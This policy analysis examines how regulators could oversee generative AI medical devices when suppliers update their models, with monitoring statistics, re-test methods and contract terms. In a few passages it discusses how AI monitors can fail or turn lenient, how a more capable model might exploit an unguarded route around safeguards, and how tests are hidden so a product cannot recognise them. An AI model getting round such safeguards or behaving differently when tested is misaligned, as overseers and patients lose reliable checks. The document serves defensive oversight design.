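On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's 2019 paper on machine learning preceded the main guidance by years, so formal policy on generative AI could also take years.

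The paper lists the parts of a device that can change after release: the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, user interface and orchestration logic (the code that decides what the system does and in what order) (Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026)). It also distinguishes between intentional changes by the manufacturer, changes that occur as the model evolves without anyone deciding to modify the device, and another company's updates to the foundation model (Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)).

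The FDA is considering controls that range from having the manufacturer document a change within its own quality management system to having it obtain the FDA's authorisation before making the change (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The FDA asks which changes should stay inside the quality system and how a manufacturer should detect and respond to a supplier's update, and it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do so. Requiring prior authorisation makes little sense for an update that the manufacturer discovers only afterwards, so a rule for such updates would also have to specify whether the product may stay in use during the assessment.

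The paper suggests scaling the evidence to the risk, with risk judged by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score would count as less risky than a firm instruction to seek emergency care, and prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would count as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Covington notes that the paper does not specify which tests or monitoring each level of risk would require.

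A supplier's update could move a product up this scale. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make an instruction less directive. Suppose one model tells patients that chest pain has several possible causes, and its successor tells them to go to hospital at once. The second answer may be better advice, but patients will act on it more readily, so errors in it matter more. A firm that checked only factual accuracy after the update would miss this change.

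### Repeating the tests after an update

The FDA is considering modelling its first review of a device on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would test the finished device on a set of benchmarks and then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. The second step could use shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live hospital workflow but staff do not see or use its outputs.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten groups of benchmark tests, which cover the recognition of emergencies, resistance to false reassurance, consistency over repeated runs, and performance for different groups of patients. A manufacturer using the list would have looked for some of the behaviour that OpenAI missed in April 2025. The first results would serve as a baseline, and the manufacturer would test the same capabilities again after a change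 to the model, prompt or guardrails. A predetermined change control plan could authorise some of these changes in advance, though the FDA recognises that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully beforehand.

The paper describes three ways a manufacturer could monitor the system between changes: repeating the benchmark periodically against thresholds set in advance, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance as patients, data or parts of the model change. Repeating the benchmark is the best way to detect a supplier's update because the inputs stay the same. Clinicians reviewing real cases can find failures that the benchmark does not cover, but they may struggle to tell whether unusual outputs come from a changed model or from an unusual mix of patients that week.

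Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, asked the agency in October 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. A nightly test is a sensible control for the triage assistant, and a few hundred short cases should not cost much to run. Each run sends the test cases to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier to train on them, and the firm should keep other cases that it never uses for monitoring.

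The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and acknowledges that someone would have to evaluate those agents too. If the monitor and the product run on the same foundation model, one update could make the product worse and the monitor more lenient at the same time. A firm can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of another supplier's model as the monitor and having people check a sample of its judgements.

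### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release measures one model version, fixed months before launch, on one population, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The exchange would also let companies postpone some costs until they had revenue, which would suit Innolitics' clients.

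The argument is strongest for a product built on a supplier's model. If the supplier retires models after a year or two, a long clinical study may describe a version that patients can no longer use. But monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and it protects later patients only if somebody can stop the product quickly. The argument is therefore much stronger for a tool that drafts explanations for a doctor than for one that starts treatment by itself.

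In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA would make the exchange in practice. The agency's device centre offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to follow through. She adds that some of the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. Under the current quality rules, manufacturers must verify a released device again when they change its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without a design change.

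### Master files for foundation models

A product maker usually cannot tell the FDA how its supplier trained the model or what the supplier knows about the model's failures. The discussion paper suggests extending an existing procedure, the device master file, to foundation models. A supplier could choose to send confidential information directly to the FDA. With the supplier's permission, a product maker could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster compares this to a capsule maker showing its recipe to the regulator but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

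The file could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, guardrails, and results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups. The most useful entries for later updates would be the availability of audit logs and the supplier's commitments to notify customers of changes. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each product maker would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

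Suppliers may not want to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier that sells to every industry might gain little from the few customers that make medical devices. A master file could also become outdated, just as an exit report can. It should therefore identify the model version it describes, and the FDA should learn of a new version before product makers rely on the old file for it.

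### Agents

The paper discusses agents separately. Many administrative uses in health care may fall outside device law, but an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could fall within it. The FDA asks how autonomy, the use of outside tools and long chains of actions should affect the standard a product must meet, particularly when people have fewer chances to review each step. The proposed benchmark for agents would test whether they plan within safe limits, recognise when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action.

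Supplier updates are harder to assess when the system is an agent, because a small difference early in a task can alter every later step. If a new model misreads an error message from the hospital's booking system as a confirmation, it might tell a patient that an appointment exists and close the case. A test of the model's medical knowledge would not reveal this error. The firm would have to rerun whole tasks, including some in which the tools fail.

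### The comments filed by October 2026

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies, not clinicians, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing when the choice is between a doctor and a product maker, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the product maker and its model supplier, which may be the only one to know that the model has changed.

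The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the views of a business federation whose members include both device manufacturers and foundation model suppliers. The Chamber supports the two measures of risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples for applying them. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. It also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to claims of general "competency". Task-specific tests would be a better baseline for supplier updates, because a product maker could show which tasks the new model performed worse on and switch off only those.

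### UpDoc's narrower design

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281), is an early example of a cleared product that uses a language model. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol inside the product makes the decisions, and a clinician supervises. This design limits the damage a new model could do, because replacing the model leaves the protocol unchanged.

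The protocol still depends on what the model passes to it. If a patient said "one-eighteen" and a new model recorded 180, the protocol could apply its rules correctly to the wrong number. The maker of a product with this design should test after each model change whether the model still extracts the right facts and reports the protocol's answer accurately. Innolitics does not describe any terms in the clearance about model changes. A clinic that buys the product should therefore ask the company which model version the FDA reviewed and what would happen if the supplier retired it.

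### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system, including a model supplied by another company. If a supplier's update makes the system breach the Act's requirements, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if the provider changed nothing.

Article 53 requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation up to date. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, with an exemption for some open-source models. It sets no minimum notice period for changes, so a supplier could arguably comply by publishing the new documentation on the day it releases the new version.

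Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A triage firm could use this article to ask for advance notice and time to test, but it lists neither, and the parties could disagree about what is necessary. The article also allows the AI Office to draw up voluntary template contract terms, which would be especially useful to small firms.

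The Act leaves open whether a supplier becomes the provider of a high-risk system by updating a hosted model. A third party, such as a hospital, becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system. Read literally, this might include a supplier whose update changes the system enough. But the supplier may not know which of its thousands of customers run high-risk systems, and the product maker chose to connect its product to a model that could change. A product maker would be unwise to rely on the literal reading, and should describe foreseeable model updates and the tests for them in its first conformity assessment.

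### Contract terms a sandbox could require

Hall Render advises companies to review their suppliers' terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incidents and contingency plans. A sandbox regulator could turn this advice into exit conditions. The table gives possible terms for the triage firm, with illustrative periods.

| Term | What the supplier would promise | What a small firm can do without it |
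|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days' notice of retirement and 30 days' notice of changes to the model, filters or routing; immediate notice of emergency changes | Follow public announcements and run a nightly test |
| Version access | A fixed version that stays available until the regulator has decided on its replacement | Use a fixed ID and start testing successors early |
| Test access | Use of the new version before the switch, with no training on the firm's test cases | Test while both versions are on sale; use invented cases first |
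| Rollback | A return to the tested version for at least 30 days after the switch, unless that version is unsafe | Keep a second tested model, or a procedure that works without AI |
| Change records | An identifier and dated log for the whole service, including safeguards | Save outputs from a fixed set of cases to show when behaviour changed |

A small firm can probably get some of these terms without negotiating. Some suppliers' standard services already include fixed IDs and public retirement notices, and old and new versions are often available together for a while. The firm is much less likely to persuade a supplier to keep an old model running or to disclose every change to a filter. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars a month has little to offer in return, and the supplier may have good reasons to refuse, such as the need to block a new kind of attack at once.

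If a regulator made every contract term compulsory, it would favour large companies and suppliers that sell products built on their own models. The regulator could instead ask a supplier for one set of commitments covering every firm in the sandbox, which the supplier would have more reason to accept than a request from a single start-up. If the supplier still refuses, the regulator should drop the contract clause and require the firm to be able to detect a change, stop the product and continue the service safely without it. The triage firm could meet this condition with a nightly test, an off switch and nurses who still know how to rank patients themselves. A firm whose product acts without anyone able to take over would need stronger commitments from its supplier, or a model it hosts itself.

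## Setting triggers for re-evaluation and the response to each

A nightly test or an off switch protects patients only if someone is required to act on the test results or use the switch. Exit terms should therefore set re-evaluation triggers, which are the events, measurements and dates that require the firm or the regulator to assess the system again.

The table gives a sample clause for each of six kinds of trigger, written for the hospital triage assistant. The numbers are illustrative.

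| Trigger | Sample clause | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared change | "The firm shall send the regulator the new version record 30 days before it changes the model, a tool's permissions or the alert threshold." | Planned releases | Changes that the firm hides, overlooks or never hears about |
| Fall in performance | "If reviewers find eight or more serious errors in a month's random sample of 300 outputs, the firm shall notify the regulator within two working days and start a re-test within seven days." | Drift; harmful updates that nobody announced | Small declines; harm to small groups |
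| New use or population | "The firm shall re-test before the assistant serves patients under 18 or any department other than emergency." | Expansion beyond the people in the test | New habits among the same users |
| Incident | "The firm shall report any death or serious injury in which the assistant may have played a part within two days of learning of the injury." | Failures that no test foresaw | Harm that nobody connects with the assistant |
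| Gain in capability | "The firm shall re-test all permissions and safeguards if a new version completes any of the 50 forbidden tasks that the tested version failed to complete." | Abilities that make old safeguards inadequate | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Date | "The approval lapses 12 months after the last full test unless the firm has passed another." | Slow changes that stay below every other threshold | Anything that happens between two dates |

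A clause on new uses works only if someone can observe those uses. The triage firm can observe some of them, because its record reader already receives each patient's age and department, and ordinary software can use these to count or refuse cases. The firm would have to visit the wards and ask whether nurses have started using the assistant's explanations to choose treatments, because the software cannot detect that.

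A gain in capability is a reason to test a product again, even though a more capable model usually scores better, because some safeguards are adequate only if the model is not capable enough to get around them. If the hospital's server left open a route to the bed-booking system that the tested model never managed to use, a stronger model might use it. A model's failure in a test is also weak evidence that it lacks an ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better prompting or better software around the model may bring out more ability.

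Date triggers are the simplest to check, but they can lead to hurried testing. Anthropic's first safety policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late because its teams were still improving their methods for bringing out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company was probably right that three days made little difference to safety, but it was also free to relax its own deadline. Under the sandbox's exit terms, the regulator should control the date and could allow a short grace period if the firm has started the test and has not changed the system.

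### Rules for frontier models

The most detailed published triggers apply to foundation models, not to the products built on them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's triggers for models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

The code has two levels of assessment. The company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and has to justify. These might be a period of time, an amount of computing power used in training, or the opening of the model to more users. It must complete a full risk assessment before it releases the model. It must then repeat the assessment, apart from any parts that are still appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include:

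- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving either this model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the old assessment was materially inaccurate;
- a condition that the company itself named in advance as one that would undermine its case.

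A sandbox regulator could borrow several of these directly. If another company's triage product built on the same foundation model missed cases of sepsis, the triage firm should check its own product without waiting for a patient to be harmed. The last example is also easy to add to an exit report. The firm would list the facts its evidence depends on, such as "nurses enter a full set of vital signs", and would have to re-test if any of them stopped being true.

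A company that deliberately changes its model must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define. A company must also update its report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being as safe as one already assessed.

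The deadlines for incidents are much more exact. A company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights within fifteen. But the period begins only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly gets longer to report. The sample clause for the triage assistant avoids this by counting from the day the company learns of the injury.

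The code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, but they have to show compliance in another way. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

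California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. Developers do not need the state's consent to release a model.

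SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe its own test in a published safety framework, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a test.

The law's incident rules have firm deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but they cover only a few kinds of event, such as injury caused by loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A triage assistant that missed one heart attack a week would not meet that threshold.

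### What developers have promised

OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework gives examples of when the company will update a report under the EU code, including after further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, but it doesn't state a test for when a model is "substantially modified" under California law. It is also looser than the code. The code lets a company skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities "have not changed", while OpenAI's framework requires only that they "have not materially changed". The code also commits companies to lighter evaluations at trigger points, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" conduct them. The document is a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may be stricter.

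In its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An October 2024 version of the policy instead required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning. An outsider with access to the company's records could have checked those numbers, whereas "significantly more capable" is a judgement. But compute is a rough guide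 to ability, and a company can improve a model considerably without a fourfold increase.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026, which are meant to reveal less extreme risks before a model reaches a critical level. A similar warning level would suit a sandbox because it would give the firm time to prepare a re-test. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same is largely true of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic commissions an outside check each year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether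 its conclusions were right.

None of these rules would reopen the triage assistant's approval, because a new model could be worse at recognising chest pain without creating any catastrophic risk. But firms that rent the models can still use the published reports as a signal. An exit term could require the triage firm to run its own tests whenever its supplier publishes a new transparency report for the model it uses.

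### What 300 reviews a month can detect

Suppose doctors review a random sample of 300 of the triage assistant's outputs each month, and 1% normally contain a serious error, such as an urgent case that produced no alert. The assistant missed 6% of urgent cases in the sandbox test, so if about one patient in six is urgent, roughly 1% of outputs should be missed urgent cases.

The expected number is therefore three a month, but the actual number will vary by chance. When errors are rare and independent, the Poisson formula gives the probability of finding exactly *k* errors when the expected number is *m*: *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!. Adding up the probabilities for eight or more errors, with *m* = 3, gives the probability that an alarm set at eight would sound in a given month.

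At an error rate of 1%, three errors are expected each month, and the alarm sounds in about 1.2% of months, which is roughly one false alarm every seven years. If the true error rate doubles to 2%, six errors are expected, and the alarm sounds in only about 26% of months. If the rate quadruples to 4%, it sounds in about 91%.

If an assistant's rate of serious errors doubled, the hospital would therefore wait almost four months on average for the alarm, with a 41% chance of no alarm in the first three months. An assistant that handled 6,000 patients a month would make about 60 extra serious errors each month.

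The firm can catch more problems by lowering the alarm or by reviewing more outputs.

| Outputs reviewed each month | Alarm sounds at | False alarms (share of months) | Doubled error rate caught | Quadrupled error rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 errors | 1.2% | 26% | 91% |
| 300 | 6 errors | 8.4% | 55% | 98% |
| 600 | 13 errors | 0.9% | 42% | Over 99% |
| 1,200 | 21 errors | 1.2% | 76% | Over 99% |

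Lowering the alarm threshold to six errors requires no extra reviews, but it produces about one false alarm a year. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look, but too high if it shuts the product down. The firm could therefore use two thresholds, reviewing another 300 outputs at six errors and notifying the regulator at eight.

At five minutes per review, a doctor needs 25 hours a month for 300 reviews and 100 hours for 1,200. A regulator that asks for "monthly monitoring" without specifying a sample size will probably get the smaller sample, and months with no detected decline may then reassure everyone more than they should. The exit terms should define the smallest decline that matters and require enough reviews to detect it.

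Even a good monthly sample cannot replace a test before release. Suppose an update cuts the share of urgent cases escalated from 94% to 91%, which increases missed cases by half. The alarm set at eight missed cases would go off in only about 9% of months. Comparing both versions on the same 1,000 urgent cases before release would be much more likely to detect the drop.

Small groups need their own samples. Patients who needed an interpreter made up 8% of the urgent cases in the sandbox test. If their share of the monthly sample were similar, the doctors would review 24 of their cases a month and expect one serious error every four months, too few to reveal any trend. The firm should review extra cases from this group and report them separately so that they do not distort the overall rate.

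The reviewers can also become less accurate over time. If tired doctors began to miss a fifth of the serious errors, the chance of detecting a doubled error rate in a given month would fall from 26% to 11%. The firm can check for this by adding some old cases with known errors to the cases the doctors review.

Another AI model could grade every output instead of a sample. Garcia and colleagues expect such graders to reveal drift sooner than occasional human reviews, and at a lower cost. They add that a grader must first be shown to match human judgements and must be checked regularly, because its errors carry over into the assessment of the product. Some graders give longer answers higher scores, for example, so a triage update that made explanations wordier could look like an improvement. The firm could use a grader to pick out suspicious cases for the doctors, but it should also keep the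 random sample, because the alarm's error rates apply only to cases chosen at random.

### Finding changes that nobody declared

A regulator can look for undeclared changes in the firm's records or in the product's behaviour.

Log inspection is the more direct method. The product can record a hash of its prompt, guidelines and settings every time it starts, and the inspector can compare these hashes with the version record. A firm could edit its own logs, so it should send the regulator a hash of each day's log, which would expose any later alteration. The inspector should also ask for documents the firm did not write, such as the model supplier's invoices, which usually list the models the customer used. A bill for an unapproved model is strong evidence that the firm used it. Logs are much less useful for detecting changes the supplier makes to a model, because the firm may record the same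 model name before and after.

To check behaviour, a regulator can send the product a fixed set of questions at intervals, preferably through an ordinary account so that the firm cannot recognise the test and treat it differently. The questions must have a range of correct answers. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. When Narayanan and Kapoor added numbers that were not prime, the March version still almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The model's behaviour had changed, but neither version could do the task, so the original test had not shown a loss of ability.

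Checking whether today's answers match the old ones word for word is also not enough, since language models often vary their wording without any update. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of a model and from the online service under test, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their best measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is large when answers resemble others from their own set more than they resemble answers from the other set. If chance alone would rarely produce such a large value, the two models probably differ.

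With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money, adding a hidden watermark and training it further. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

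This is strong evidence that a model's name does not guarantee its behaviour. The 11 services were not necessarily worse, because a compressed model can give different answers that are just as accurate. The method also needs reference answers to compare against. Anyone can generate these for Llama by downloading it, but the triage firm's model is available only from its supplier, so the regulator would have to collect them during the sandbox, perhaps by running 200 invented patients through the tested version 20 times each and storing the results.

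*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) showed that tests based only on text can miss subtle changes, such as a provider sending just some requests to a cheaper model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reveal more, but many providers do not disclose them. Where they are available, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) could detect a single step of further training from one word of output per request, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

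A test this sensitive will also react to changes that make no difference to patients, so a positive result should lead to questions for the firm and a run of the clinical tests before any penalty. The regulator should repeat the comparison first, because a monthly test with a 1% false alarm rate will produce a false alarm about once every eight years for each product. With 50 such products, the regulator would get one about every two months.

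### Matching the response to the trigger

The possible responses range from making a record to revoking the approval. In between, the firm may have to notify the regulator, re-test the system, limit its use, roll back to an earlier version or suspend the service. The table matches these responses to the triage assistant's triggers, again with illustrative deadlines.

| What has happened | Response | Who decides, and how fast | What users do meanwhile |
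|---|---|---|---|
| A change on the agreed list passes its tests | Record | The firm, before release | Use the new version |
| The firm proposes any other significant change | Notify and re-test | The regulator, within 30 days of a complete notice | Keep using the approved version |
| Six or seven serious errors in a month | Record, and review 300 more outputs | The firm, within a week | Carry on as normal |
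| Eight or more serious errors in a month | Notify and re-test; roll back if a recent update is the likely cause | The firm's clinical safety lead, within one working day | Nurses rank each patient before they see the score |
| The hospital wants to use it for children | Limit use to adults, and re-test | The regulator, after the re-test | Nurses assess children without the assistant |
| A new version can complete a forbidden task | Keep it out of service until new safeguards pass | The firm at once; the regulator before release | Keep using the approved version |
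| A patient dies after a missed alert | Notify, and suspend the affected function | The hospital or the firm, at once; the regulator reviews the decision within two days | Nurses work unaided |
| The regulator finds an undeclared change | Roll back and re-test | The regulator, after giving the firm two working days to explain | Nurses rank each patient before they see the score |
| The date for a full test passes | Suspend after a 14-day grace period | Automatic | Nurses work unaided |
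| The firm concealed a change, or cannot correct a serious fault | Revoke | A panel at the regulator, within 30 days of hearing the firm | The service stays suspended |

After a possible injury, whoever can act fastest should decide whether to shut the assistant down. The hospital's duty manager can switch it off in a minute, whereas a regulator may not see a report until after the weekend. The exit terms should protect the hospital from contractual penalties if a precautionary shutdown turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting the service is less urgent, so that decision can wait for the regulator.

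Rolling back is often the quickest remedy after a bad update, but it fails in several common situations. If performance fell because the hospital's patients had changed, the old version will face the same patients and may do even worse than the new one. The supplier may have retired the old model, or the old version may have a security flaw that the update fixed. The old software may also be unable to read the hospital's records if their format has changed. The triage firm should rehearse a rollback before exit and again after every major update, and it needs to know how long one takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025.

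A rollback also does not undo what the faulty version has already done. The firm must be able to list the patients that version ranked, so that the hospital can contact those who may have gone home with an urgent condition. The firm can do this only if every stored output includes a version number. Ong and colleagues warn that an uncorrected invented detail can pass from one clinical note into the next until no one can trace its source. Samwald and colleagues require companies to keep incident records for at least five years, which is a sensible minimum for the stored outputs too.

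Suspending a product can also harm people who have come to depend on it. The triage nurses can work without the assistant, though probably more slowly. The lender's repayment assistant may be a borrower's only way to reach the lender at night, and a borrower who cannot reschedule a payment may incur a fee. If the fault is in the rescheduling tool, a narrower response would be better. The lender could turn off that tool, let the assistant continue to explain the options, waive late fees during the outage and have staff call the affected borrowers.

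The terms must also settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. For a low-risk change, silence can count as consent. For a change that could cause serious harm, the firm should stay on the approved version and have the right to a decision from a named senior official within, say, ten more working days. Without this right, the firm could face an open-ended wait like the one that contributed to Upstart's departure from its no-action letter.

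A sandbox authority, such as one in the EU, may lack the legal powers for some of these responses after exit. A regulator can withdraw a letter of comfort it has issued, which removes the firm's protection but does not stop the service. The exit terms should therefore name the authority responsible for each response and require that it receive the version record and monitoring results in advance. If no authority has the power to suspend the service, the firm can promise in its contracts with hospitals to stop it when a trigger occurs, and the hospitals can then enforce that promise.

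## Re-testing an updated system

In a re-test, the firm compares an updated system with a version that has already passed, to find out whether the update has lost more performance than the regulator will accept. The firm and the regulator should agree on the method before anyone sees the results. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the comparison versions, normally the one from the sandbox test and the one now in use, as the FDA advises for devices with change plans.
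2. Fix the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that still passes.
3. Select cases that the developers have not seen and whose correct answers are known.
4. Run both versions on the same cases.
5. Examine each important subgroup, and every case that only the old version got right.
6. Decide by the rule agreed at the start. If the update fails, keep the old version.
7. Record the method, the results and any failed attempts.

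If the supplier has retired the old model, the firm can still compare the new version's answers with the old version's stored answers, but only on cases the old version has already answered.

### Showing that an update is no worse

A small test that finds no statistically significant decline is weak evidence that an update performs as well as the previous version, though firms sometimes release updates on that basis. For example, if an update misses four more urgent patients in every hundred, a test on 100 urgent cases would usually find no significant decline, because chance alone could explain a difference of that size.

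In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that was slightly too harmful in one of 32 subgroups, with 512 cases in each. A rule that blocked only updates with a detected decline released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test.

In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the update is unacceptable, and the firm needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. For the triage assistant's sensitivity, the share of urgent cases it escalates, the update passes if

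*d* − 1.96 × *SE* > −*M*

Here *d* is the new version's sensitivity minus the old version's, *M* is the margin, and *SE* is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in *d*. The figure 1.96 sets the one-sided error at 2.5%, so an update whose true loss of sensitivity equals *M* would pass one test in 40. A smaller sample has a larger standard error, which makes the test harder to pass.

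Setting the margin is a medical judgement. With a margin of two percentage points, the regulator accepts up to 20 missed patients per 1,000 urgent cases on top of the 60 that the tested version missed. The firm needs a separate margin for false alarms.

### How many cases the test needs

The triage firm wants an 80% chance of passing if its update is exactly as good as the tested version, which escalated 94% of urgent cases. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. If the firm tests the two versions on separate samples, the number of urgent cases it needs for each is

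*n* = (1.960 + 0.8416)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.02²

The value 0.8416 is the normal quantile for 80% power. The calculation is 7.849 × 0.1128 / 0.0004 = 2,213.4, so the firm needs 2,214 urgent cases per version, or 4,428 in all.

It needs far fewer if it runs both versions on the same cases. A patient whom both versions escalate, or both miss, adds nothing to the difference between them. Only disagreements matter, an observation that Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, traces to the statistician McNemar in 1947. If the versions disagree on 4% of urgent cases, the calculation becomes

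*n* = 7.849 × 0.04 / 0.02² = 784.9

The firm therefore needs about 785 urgent cases in total. Both calculations assume that the versions are equally good, the cases are independent, and the sample is large enough for a normal approximation. The 4% is a guess until the firm has run a pilot. At 8%, the firm would need 1,570 cases. If the rate were 4% but the update were one percentage point worse, the firm would need 3,132 cases for the same chance of passing.

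Suppose the firm uses 1,000 new urgent cases and the tested version again escalates 940. The update misses 23 of those 940 but catches 17 that the tested version missed, so it escalates 934. The difference is −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.63 points based on the 40 cases on which the versions disagree. The lower limit is −0.6 − 1.96 × 0.63, or about −1.8 points, so the update passes. If it had missed 25 and caught 15, it would have escalated 930, a measured loss of only one point, but the lower limit would have been −2.2 points and it would have failed.

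### Subgroups

The overall test provides little information about small groups. The sandbox test included only 80 urgent cases in which the patient needed an interpreter. If the old and updated versions disagree on 4% of these cases, the uncertainty is about 4.4 points in either direction, so an update that was exactly as good as the old version could not pass a two-point margin. Even with a five-point margin, the firm would need about 252 such cases if the versions disagreed on 8% of them, which it could collect from more hospitals. If it can't find enough, the regulator has to choose between a wider margin and having nurses rank these patients without the system until there is more data.

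Zhang and colleagues explain that a firm whose update must pass a test in every subgroup does not need a stricter error limit for each test, because an update that harms one group will rarely pass that group's test. But each added group gives a good update another chance to fail. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test images of each digit, too few to rule out a loss on some digit. Their procedure therefore kept the old version every time, even though the new versions averaged 95.7% accuracy and the old version 94.8%.

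### Small losses over many updates

If the firm compares each update only with its predecessor, a two-point margin allows five updates to lower sensitivity from 94% to 84%. The assistant would then miss 160 of every 1,000 urgent patients instead of 60, even though each update stayed within the margin.

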